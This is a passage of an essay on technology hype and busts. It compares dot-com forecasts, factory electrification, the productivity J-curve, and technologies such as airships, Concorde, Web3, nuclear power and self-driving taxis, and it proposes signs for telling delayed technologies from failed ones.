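| 2002 | 1,336 | 80,000–140,000 | 1.5% |

The number of people online also rose, from about 369 million worldwide in August 2000 to 513 million a year later, according to estimates by the survey firm Nua listed on the internet-history site Netvalley. Such estimates combined surveys with different methods, so it is more certain that the number rose than by how much. Traffic is still rising, though more slowly. It grew by 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024 at the exchanges where networks hand traffic to one another, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025).

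Online shopping took much longer to become important than the investors of 1999 expected. Its share of American retail sales was 0.8% in the first quarter of 2000 and 1.1% for most of 2001. It reached 2.3% in early 2005, 4.2% in early 2010, 6.9% in early 2015 and 10% in early 2019. The pandemic lifted it from 11.9% to 16.3% in one quarter of 2020, and when shops reopened it fell for the first time in the series. It did not pass 16.3% until late 2025.

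In August 2026 the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put e-commerce at 17.1% of US retail sales for the second quarter. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) gives a third-quarter share of nearly 18%, but the bureau has revised its estimates since August, so part of the apparent rise may come from the revision. Total retail sales include cars and petrol, which few people buy online, so the share for toys or books is much higher.

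### Forecasts and the years they came true

Some of the forecasts of the late 1990s had dates attached, which makes them easy to check.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data will overtake voice on American networks around 2002 (Coffman and Odlyzko) | 1998 | True by the end of 2002, on their own estimates |
| Network capacity will be chronically scarce (the telecoms analyst Jack Grubman) | 1998 | A glut by 2001 |
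| By about 2005 it will be clear that the internet matters no more to the economy than the fax machine (Krugman) | 1998 | Wrong |
| American online retail sales will reach $184 billion in 2004 (the research firm Forrester) | 1999 | Reached in 2011 |
| Traditional retailers will soon be a thing of the past (Lenk) | 2000 | More than 82% of sales still happen offline in 2026 |

Coffman and Odlyzko forecast well by extending a growth rate they had measured. Online sales reached the level Forrester predicted, but took twelve years instead of the five it had expected. Toys "R" Us, Lenk's target, closed its American shops in 2018, though debts from a 2005 buyout were a large part of the reason.

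Grocery delivery failed in the dot-com crash and later worked with a different business model. Webvan, founded in 1996, planned automated warehouses in 26 American cities and started building them before it had enough customers. Groceries earn thin profits, and the warehouses needed thousands of orders a day to pay for themselves. The company closed in July 2001, having lost more than $800 million. Instacart, founded in 2012, built no warehouses at first. Customers ordered on their phones, and freelance shoppers collected the goods from ordinary supermarkets. By then most people had fast connections and many had smartphones. Private investors valued Instacart at $39 billion in 2021, but it was worth only about $10 billion when it sold shares to the public two years later.

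Ideas can fail more than once before they succeed. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko looked back at forecasts from around 1970 that electronic cash, distance learning and video telephones would fill the data networks. All three had disappointed by 2001 but are ordinary now.

### Where the sceptics went wrong

After the crash, some people decided that the internet itself had been oversold. In December 2000, the *Daily Mail* in London suggested that it might be a passing fad, because researchers had found that millions of people were giving it up. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 people widely thought neither online search nor online advertising had any business case. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had criticised advertising-funded search engines in 1998, but they later built one of the world's most profitable companies on search advertising.

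Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, gave a more careful warning in June 2000 that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. Amazon survived and reported its first quarterly profit for the end of 2001. But its shares fell by more than 80% after his warning, so anyone who sold on his advice avoided a heavy loss.

Odlyzko had the best data of anyone and still misjudged how people would use the network. In 2002 he predicted that people would mostly download files, that streaming (watching a video as it arrives) would not dominate, and that internet costs did not threaten Blockbuster, the video-rental chain. His reasons were sensible, because streaming barely showed up in measured traffic and the post already delivered films cheaply. But Netflix began streaming in 2007, and Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010. In the same talk he had said that new technologies take about a decade to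 spread, which would have been a better guide to video than his own forecast. A year earlier, Coffman and Odlyzko had written that it is hard to predict which services people will adopt, but that a service that has caught on often grows at a steady rate for a long time.

### Whether the leftover fibre made the later internet possible

People who defend bubbles often say that the telecoms companies' losses paid for the modern internet. In *The World Is Flat* (2005), the journalist Thomas Friedman argued that the surplus of cable made it cheap to connect American companies to workers in India. Some of the cable did sell for a small fraction of its cost. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt, and a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the conglomerate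 Tyco more than $2 billion. Most of the American cable lay idle at first, and a widely repeated estimate from 2002 put the share of fibre in use at under 3%.

But the cheap new fibre may not have been necessary. The fibre that existed in 1997, fitted with the new optical equipment, could have carried up to 100 times as much as before, and demand had grown only fourfold by 2001. Even if demand had then doubled every year, the old cables would have lasted until about 2006. The calculation is rough, since some older fibre did not work well with the new equipment and some routes would have filled up sooner. It still suggests that companies could have waited and laid cable in response to real demand.

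Long-distance cable was also a small part of the cost of getting online. Odlyzko calculated that carrying all American backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices, while businesses alone were paying about $15 billion a year for internet connections. For a home with broadband, long-distance carriage cost about $3 a month. Most of the money went on the lines into homes and offices, which the cable surplus did not provide. But the surplus had helped to push long-distance prices down, which weakens this argument. If carriage had cost five times as much, a household would have paid $15 a month for it, which might well have slowed the spread of broadband.

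Friedman's case is strongest for undersea cables. The Swiss network's American link had at times cost more than the rest of its network, so cheaper undersea capacity made a real difference. Within the United States, the surplus probably made the internet cheaper a few years sooner, and Odlyzko regarded about $100 billion of the long-distance fibre as a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. But the fibre could lie in the ground for a decade and still work, while the routers and optical equipment that companies bought with it soon became obsolete.

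## Checking why a useful technology is late

Enthusiasts expected British railways to reach a size by 1850 that they reached only in the 1920s, and American online sales reached Forrester's forecast for 2004 seven years late. People who defend a late technology often cite such delays, along with Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They are sometimes right, but a technology that will never work also misses its forecasts, so they need to give a reason for the delay that an outsider can check.

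### A law without dates

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is unclear when he first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978, while Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* puts it in the 1960s and calls the authorship uncertain. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. He said Amara thought of it as an observation and disliked having a law named after him.

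In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider already called it a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten, so the idea was probably not new. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

Amara's law gives no time spans, so it can't turn out wrong as Licklider's and Gates's versions can. Ridley tries to supply them, suggesting that people expect too much of an invention for the first ten years, too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen, but his own examples don't fit. He notes that the linked computers in William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* looked overrated about fifteen years later, when the dot-com bubble burst, though by his timing people should have been judging them correctly then. Electric motors and light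 bulbs, which he says engineers had perfected by 1885, took until the early decades of the next century to transform factories. If the short run can last anywhere from ten years to forty, a technology that has achieved little fits the law after five years and also after thirty.

Amara's law also describes only technologies that mattered in the end. Investors in the expert systems of the 1980s overestimated them in both the short run and the long run. Anyone who applies the law to a new technology has already assumed that it will matter, which is the point in dispute. A defender of the technology needs a mechanism that could cause the delay and evidence that the mechanism is operating.

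### One motor in place of one steam engine

The best-known explanation for such a delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half.

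*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. Usually one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even if few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, everyone in the room stopped work.

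Factories began using electric motors in 1883. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but it did not change how the mill made cloth. In factories that used a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

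In the 1890s some owners went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, so that workers could switch off any group they were not using. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even the best case, a quarter of 3%, saved less than 1% of total cost. A single motor turning all the old shafts must have saved less.

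### One motor for each machine

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. It used less energy but needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. The benefit came from taking down the shafts, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, light the rooms properly and extend a building without stopping production. Workers could also control the speed of each machine more precisely. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area.

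In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The figure may be too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and manufacturers with good results were probably more likely to report them. Even a quarter of that gain would have been worth several times the saving in coal.

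The table shows how long the change took across American manufacturing. The capacity figures from 1899 onwards come from multiplying Devine's percentages by his totals.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machines | Motor capacity (thousand horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 15 | 127 |
| 1899 | under 5% | under 500 | 146 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | about 4,600 | 167 |
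| 1919 | 53% | about 15,600 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | about 33,700 | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 47% in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Motors already supplied half the power by 1919, so the number of motors does not explain the timing. Devine thinks unit drive became the usual method only around the 1920s. Nobody collected figures on this, so he infers it from engineers' debates, textbooks and the slow redesign of machinery. Factories also changed in other ways in the 1920s, including the spread of the assembly line, so unit drive probably explains only part of the faster growth.

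Several things had to be in place before unit drive could pay:

- **Machines built for motors.** An engineer named F. B. Duncan argued in 1904 that manufacturers needed to redesign machine tools completely. Several of the largest lathe makers had by then adapted about 30% of their products, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.
- **Cheap electricity.** In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from electricity companies, whose costs had fallen as they adopted large steam turbines.
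- **New buildings.** Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new factories. Expected improvements in motors were another reason to wait.
- **Know-how.** From 1905 Detroit's electricity company lent manufacturers motors and provided free engineers to install them.

All four are examples of complementary investment, meaning the other things a technology needs before its benefits appear. A decade after his first article, David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, listed more, including new skills, laws, forms of organisation and habits of mind. He thought that putting them in place typically takes decades. He called enthusiasts' tendency to see the distant result clearly but miss the obstacles nearby "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age.

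### The productivity J-curve

A technology's benefits can also seem late partly because of how productivity is measured. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains this using total factor productivity, which is output divided by all the labour and capital used to produce it. A company that adopts a major new technology spends money and working hours on training staff and redesigning its methods. Statisticians count those inputs, but they mostly don't count the trained staff and new methods as output, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. When the staff and methods later help produce more goods, statisticians count the goods but not the assets that helped produce them, so measured productivity rises above true productivity. On a graph, the error first dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

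Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of input to produce 100 units of output. At first, it uses 10 extra units of input for training and redesign, which create assets worth 10 units that the statistics leave out. Later, it returns to 100 units of ordinary input, and those assets add 5 units of output.

| | Before | While investing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted inputs | 100 | 110 | 100 |
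| Hidden inputs | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Counted output | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Hidden output | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

While the company is investing, measured productivity is 100/110, a fall of 9%, but the true ratio, 110/110, has not changed. Afterwards, measured productivity is 5% higher than at the start, although in this example the company never became more efficient. Any real improvement from the technology would add to that 5%.

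The result depends on the hidden output being worth 10. If the training turns out to be useless, that output is worth nothing and true productivity has fallen by 9%, as the statistics showed. A sound investment and a wasted one produce the same dip in measured productivity, so the dip alone is not evidence that a recovery is coming.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of hidden assets from the stock market. If a company's market value rose by more than its measured investment, they inferred that the difference reflected assets such as training and new methods. After counting the hidden assets linked to computer hardware, software and research, they calculated that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They found that the effects of AI were small but growing.

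But share prices can be badly wrong. An economist using this method during the dot-com boom could have credited eToys with vast hidden assets less than two years before it closed. The method is least reliable for a new technology in the middle of a boom, when people most want to know whether the hidden investment is worth anything.

Other measurement errors have not explained much either. David examined American productivity growth, which fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to almost nothing between 1966 and 1989. Some economists thought that official figures overstated inflation and so understated output. David showed that even a generous correction, applied only to the later period, left growth 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points lower than in the earlier period. He concluded that some of the disappointment with computers was real. A business's full cost of owning a personal computer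 could be ten times the purchase price, and staff often spent the time they saved on extra work that computers created.

### Growth from a small base

A technology that grows by a constant percentage can stay negligible for years and then become large quickly. Suppose a product has 0.1% of a market and its share doubles every two years. After four years it has 0.4%. A sceptic who draws a straight line through those figures expects about 1.5% in year 18, but if the doubling continues the share will be 51%. An enthusiast who expects half the market by year 10 is also wrong, because the share will then be 3.2%. The same growth curve can therefore lead people to make both errors in Amara's law.

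The capacity of factory motors grew somewhat like this, rising roughly thirtyfold in the 1890s, ninefold in the next decade, a little more than threefold in the one after, and twofold in the 1920s. Each decade added more horsepower than the last, but the growth rate kept falling, so a forecast that extended the rate of the 1890s would have been far too high by 1909. Relying on UUNet's outdated figure for internet traffic was the same mistake.

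*Amara's Law*, an economist's June 2026 column on Digitopoly, describes another kind of accumulation. After 1995, hundreds of thousands of companies and users experimented with the internet at the same time, copied what worked, and built on each other's results. No one could have designed the outcome, because no one had all the relevant knowledge.

Compounding growth is a weak excuse on its own for a technology's lateness. It does not require anyone to identify an obstacle, and anyone selling a product with a tiny market can claim to be at the start of a steep curve. The claim deserves weight only when it is backed by several years of measured growth and a reason to expect that growth to continue.

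### What a plea of delay has to show

The claim that a useful technology is late is credible only if its proponents can name the missing complementary investment and show that someone is making it. Factory electrification would have passed this test in 1904, when engineers had said what was missing, lathe makers were adapting their machines, and electricity companies were expanding. Digital music is a more recent case. The file-sharing service Napster proved that people wanted to download songs, but there was no legal and convenient way to sell them because licences and a way to pay were missing. Companies then pooled their patents on a new audio format, Apple built a shop around it, and streaming services later negotiated licences on a larger scale.

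The evidence on computers also fits fairly well with David's claim that companies had to retrain staff and reorganise work before computers would raise productivity. Studies of large companies in the 1990s found that those with the most computers also had more skilled workers, more training and more reorganisation. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, although David warned in 2000 that the improvement might be temporary.

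Whether more time will help depends partly on whether customers must make the missing investment once or repeatedly. A factory owner had to rearrange the machines only once. Buyers of expert systems needed specialists every year to keep the programs up to date, and more time would not have removed that cost.

Passing the test does not guarantee success. Webvan made the missing investment itself by building automated warehouses, and went bankrupt because of them. David warned that companies can put years of effort into "blind alleys". Results from places that have finished investing are stronger evidence. If missing investment explains the delay, these places should already be doing better, even while the national statistics are flat. Crocker had reports of such gains in 1901, about twenty years before output per hour surged. Early adopters are often better run than other companies, so their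 results overstate what the rest can expect. But if even they show no gain, there is little reason to expect that others will later.

The test can also reject a technology that will succeed, since people sometimes discover the missing piece only by accident. Digitopoly gives the example of VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they became enthusiastic about the coloured overlays because they could show them to patients reluctant to have a filling. Someone who defends a technology but cannot name the missing investment may still be right, but has given outsiders no reason to think so.

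### When "wait longer" excuses any failure

A critic can accept all of this and still object that someone can always name another missing investment. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained in 1997 that the long run in which computers would pay off was uncomfortably vague, and that the transition might never end. Productivity growth since then gives their complaint some support. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the joint work, Syverson (2022) pointed out that productivity growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries and that the slowdown had lasted more than 15 years. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

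The J-curve probably explains only a small part of this slowdown. In the corrected American figures, growth between 2004 and 2017 was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than the official rate, whereas Australia's growth fell by a full point. The comparison is rough because it mixes two countries and two measures of productivity. But it suggests that blaming most of the slowdown on hidden investment would require evidence of far more of it than Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

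A dated prediction is the best answer to the objection. It should state what will happen, by when, and who will measure it. The engineer G. S. Dunn said in 1904 that manufacturers would "soon" adopt individual motors even for very small machines. They did so about two decades later, but "soon" is too vague for us to say whether he was right. If he had predicted that motors would supply half of all factory power by 1919, the census would have shown that he was right. Ridley did give dates for self-driving cars. Shortly after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, he wrote that ten years later there would be a rash of reports about the cars' failure, and that ten years after that they would be appearing everywhere. The dates are useful, but the prediction also needs a number in place of "everywhere".

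Long deadlines also need milestones, since otherwise a twenty-year forecast can't be checked for twenty years. How much a missed milestone should count depends on how likely success was to be visible by then. Suppose an investor gives a technology a 50% chance of working eventually, and a 60% chance of showing results within ten years if it does work. If nothing shows, the chance that it works falls to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. If she gives it ten more years, with the same 60% chance of visible results if it works, and again sees nothing, the chance falls to 14%.

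Now suppose she had expected slow progress from the start, with only a 10% chance of visible results in the first ten years. Ten years without results would lower her estimate only from 50% to 47%. A promoter who said at the start that the technology would take thirty years can fairly ask for patience after ten. But if a promoter promised results within five years and asked for thirty only after missing that deadline, he should expect people to lower their estimates by as much as the original promise implied.

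## Recognising technologies that do not recover

Passenger airships, supersonic airliners, home 3D printing and Web3 were all hyped and then went bust, and none has come into wide use. Nuclear power and self-driving cars are harder to classify. Vaclav Smil, a scientist who writes about energy and technology, discusses airships, supersonic flight and nuclear fission together in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* describes the three as inventions that looked set to dominate. According to Kirkus Reviews, Smil thinks cheaper and less dangerous alternatives overtook them. That explanation fits airships well but the other two less well.

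### Passenger airships

The German company DELAG carried about 10,000 paying passengers by airship before the First World War and injured none of them. By the late 1910s, according to Yale Scientific, airships were flying between German cities and newspapers expected an Atlantic crossing soon. A British airship made one in 1919. Promoters imagined fleets of flying ocean liners, and in 1929 the backers of the Empire State Building added a mast to its design for docking airships. The German government put about 11 million marks into finishing the *Hindenburg*, which made 17 round trips across the Atlantic in 1936.

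In 1930 the British airship R101 crashed on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard, and Britain gave up on airships. The *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard (13 of them passengers) and a man on the ground. Its return flight was fully booked, so passengers had not lost interest in airships before the fire.

The *Hindenburg* burned because it used hydrogen. Helium does not burn, but the United States controlled almost all of it and refused to sell any to Nazi Germany. Even with helium, airships would have been limited by how little weight the gas can lift. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only about 1.1 kg, and helium lifts slightly less. The *Hindenburg* was 245 metres long and held 200,000 cubic metres of gas, enough to lift about 220 tonnes, but the ship itself, its fuel and its crew used up nearly all of that,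 and it had beds for only about 70 passengers. Carrying twice as many would have taken a ship of roughly twice the volume, still moving at about 130 km an hour. In 1939 the airline Pan Am began flying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat, which was faster and cost $375 one way, against $400 on the *Hindenburg*.

### Supersonic airliners

Jets had nearly doubled the speed of air travel in the late 1950s, and many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to come next. The US Federal Aviation Administration forecast a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde at an estimated cost of £150–170 million, and 16 airlines took options on 74 aircraft. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion.

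Concorde did what its designers had promised, crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But flying at twice the speed of sound creates a lot of drag. Concorde's wings produced about 7 tonnes of lift for each tonne of drag, while those of the Boeing 747, introduced in 1970, produced about 17. Concorde therefore burned about as much fuel taking 100 people across the Atlantic as a 747 did taking nearly four times as many. Concorde also trailed a sonic boom wherever it flew at full speed. When the American government tested people's tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise.

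Concorde's turning point came in 1973, when Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land that spring, and oil prices soared in the autumn. Only British Airways and Air France flew it in regular service, from 1976 to 2003, with 14 aircraft between them. A crash in 2000 killed 113 people and hastened its retirement, but other airlines had rejected it in 1973 because of its running costs.

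### Home 3D printing and Web3

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of material, usually melted plastic. Cheap models appeared after an important patent expired in 2009, and enthusiasts predicted that households would print their own spare parts, toys and crockery. In 2013 the printer maker Stratasys paid $403 million in shares for MakerBot, the best-known maker of home printers. Shares in a rival, 3D Systems, reached about $96 in January 2014 and fell below $10 within two years. MakerBot closed its shops in 2015 and laid off about a fifth of its staff.

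Home 3D printers worked, though they were slow and often jammed. Their main problem was that most homes had little to print. If a household makes 20 useful objects with a $300 printer, the machine alone adds $15 to the cost of each. A factory spreads the cost of its machines over millions of objects, and an online shop delivers them the next day. Manufacturers do use 3D printing for products that must differ for each customer, such as hearing aid shells.

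Web3 was meant to let users own their accounts, data and digital goods instead of leaving them with companies like Facebook. It relied on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and no single company controls. Venture capitalists invested more than $25 billion in blockchain companies in 2021. In January 2022 investors valued OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, at $13.3 billion. Trading in the collectibles collapsed that year, and in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt amid fraud.

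Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, had identified a deeper problem in January 2022. As an experiment, he made a digital collectible that looked different depending on which website displayed it. When OpenSea removed it, it also vanished from his digital wallet, because the wallet's software got its information from OpenSea. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner. He argued that people do not want to run their own servers, so a few companies end up doing it for them, as on the existing web. Web3 therefore offered most users a slower and more expensive way to do what ordinary databases already did. Many people had bought collectibles mainly to resell them, and they left when prices fell. People still use blockchains, mostly to trade cryptocurrencies and send money abroad.

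### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant today's reactors or nuclear fusion. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Power companies cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. New orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

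Nuclear power is nevertheless widely used. It supplied 17.5% of the world's electricity in 1996 and supplies about 9% now, and it supplies about two thirds of France's. Smil lists it among the disappointments, but the Washington Free Beacon's reviewer complained that he was too determined to find failed hype. Coal also kills far more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution.

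Strauss's promise failed because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2,200 megawatts, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. If the owners need to recover 8% of that each year, each kilowatt of capacity must earn $1,280 a year. Running 90% of the time, it produces about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year, so construction alone adds 16 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, and free uranium would hardly reduce the total. Even older reactors that have paid off their construction costs produce electricity for about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is low but not too cheap to meter.

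### Self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of 20 forecasts that car and technology executives made about self-driving cars by 2017. Brooks (2026) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them had reached their deadlines and none had come true. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. On 18 October 2022 Fortune published *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022), and eight days later Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI.

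By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had been selling driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix for two years. Few people noticed because there were so few rides. The figures below come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Waymo (2026) and FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*.

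| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven, but the official figure has barely moved since. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage rose by about 50% between the second quarter of 2026 and late November. Waymo may have stopped updating the ride figure, or trips may have become longer. If rides had grown as fast as mileage, there would now be about 750,000 a week. That is still short of the million that Waymo's co-chief executive was aiming for in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

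Self-driving taxis, which many people had written off, are no longer a failed technology, but they are not yet widely used. Waymo operated in 15 American cities in October 2026, up from five at the start of the year. Baidu (2026), which runs China's Apollo Go service, reported more than 390 million kilometres of autonomous driving and a presence in 30 cities worldwide, though it is only testing in some of them. Uber handles more than 200 million trips and deliveries a week, about 400 times as many as Waymo.

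They may not make money either. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear.

Brooks disputes that anyone has delivered what the executives promised, which was cars that people could own and that needed no human help. Waymo runs taxis in limited areas, and remote staff can help when a car's software cannot resolve a situation. Companies do not publish how often this happens, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. A backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Brooks thinks the rate of human help will decide whether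 the taxis are profitable. He is right that companies replaced the original promise with a narrower one. But passengers pay for a ride with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2018 Brooks did not expect a service that looked like this before 2032.

### When "failed" means "not yet"

In October 2022, self-driving cars looked like a failed technology. Electric cars had looked like one for much longer. About a third of the cars on American roads in 1900 were electric, but petrol cars had replaced them by the 1920s. Better batteries brought them back, and in 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. It would have been correct to call electric cars a failed technology in 1930 or 1990, because the label describes only what has happened so far.

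*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* says Web3 and home 3D printers have not come back, "or at least not yet". *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) recounts a similar case that the investor Michael Mullany found in a 1995 chart of promising technologies. People had thought speech recognition was almost ready, but it took decades longer.

A technology can also come to look less successful, as nuclear power has since its share of the world's electricity peaked in 1996. To compare cases fairly, an observer should choose a waiting period in advance. With a period of 20 years from the bust, airships and supersonic airliners have failed, while home 3D printing and Web3 are still undecided. Instacart was founded eleven years after Webvan collapsed, and Web3 has had only four years since its bust. Even the settled cases could change. In June 2025 President Trump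 ordered the aviation authorities to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land, although that would not reduce the fuel bill.

### What stopped them

Concorde and nuclear power both ran into a cost floor, a cost that remains however much engineers improve everything else. Concorde's came from drag and nuclear power's from construction. Physics limits construction costs much less than it limits the cost of drag, since some countries have built reactors far more cheaply than the United States.

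Cheaper substitutes hurt all four failed technologies. Airships lost to aeroplanes, Concorde to the 747, home printers to factories and Web3 to ordinary databases. Some of the substitutes were older than the technology they replaced, and others were newer. Airships were also held back because hydrogen was unsafe and gas can lift only a little weight. Concorde's sonic boom kept it off routes over land.

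Home 3D printers and Web3 lacked demand beyond enthusiasts. This is perhaps the hardest cause of failure to spot early, because enthusiasts are the first to buy successful technologies too. It is also the hardest to fix, because engineers can make a printer faster and cheaper without giving households more reasons to use it.

### Five signs to look for during a bust

Railways, factory electricity and the internet differed from these technologies in ways that people could have looked for at the time:

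1. Paying use keeps growing. British railway revenue rose every year while share prices fell, and online shopping grew through the dot-com crash.
2. Performance or cost keeps improving. Engineers multiplied the capacity of optical fibre about 100 times in four years.
3. People have identified the missing complementary investment and are making it. Lathe makers were adapting their machines to electric motors by 1904.
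4. No cheaper substitute does the job. Stagecoaches could not match a train's fares or speed.
5. No fixed limit stands near. Nothing in physics prevented a much larger internet.

The table applies the signs to each case as it stood at the time of its bust. Factory electricity had a long delay but no comparable bust, so its row uses 1904. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be reversed.

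| Case and year | Paying use growing | Performance or cost improving | Missing investment under way | No cheaper substitute | No fixed limit near | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1847 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Transformed the economy |
| Factory electricity, 1904 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Transformed the economy |
| Internet, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Transformed the economy |
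| Nuclear power, 1979 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Wide use, far below the promise |
| Self-driving cars, 2022 | Barely | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Growing, not yet in wide use |
| Airships, 1937 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Failed |
| Supersonic airliners, 1973 | No | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| Home 3D printing, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Failed so far |
| Web3, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Failed so far |

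Growing use is weak evidence that a technology will recover. Passengers were still booking airship cabins in 1937, and hobbyists bought more 3D printers in 2015 than in 2014. Nuclear output rose for decades after 1979 because companies were finishing reactors they had ordered earlier, so new orders would have been a better guide. The reasons customers pay also matter. Web3's use grew quickly until 2022 because buyers hoped to resell at a profit, and eToys attracted customers by selling toys below cost. Waymo also loses money, so demand for its rides may depend on prices that don't cover its costs.

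Almost everything improves during a boom, so the second sign is weak on its own. Web3 meets this test because Ethereum, its main blockchain, cut its electricity use by more than 99% in September 2022, but high electricity use was not what kept ordinary people away. The improvement has to be in whatever is holding customers back, which for self-driving cars would be safety and the amount of human help they need. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 crashes causing injury over 270 million miles. The estimate is the company's own, and it doesn't show whether the cars need less human help than before.

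The substitute column would have misled people in both directions. Steam was often cheaper than electricity, yet factories switched to electricity because it allowed a better layout. The airship had no rival for flying across the Atlantic in 1937, but it had one by 1939. An observer has to compare the technology with what its rivals will soon be able to do, which means forecasting the rivals as well as the technology.

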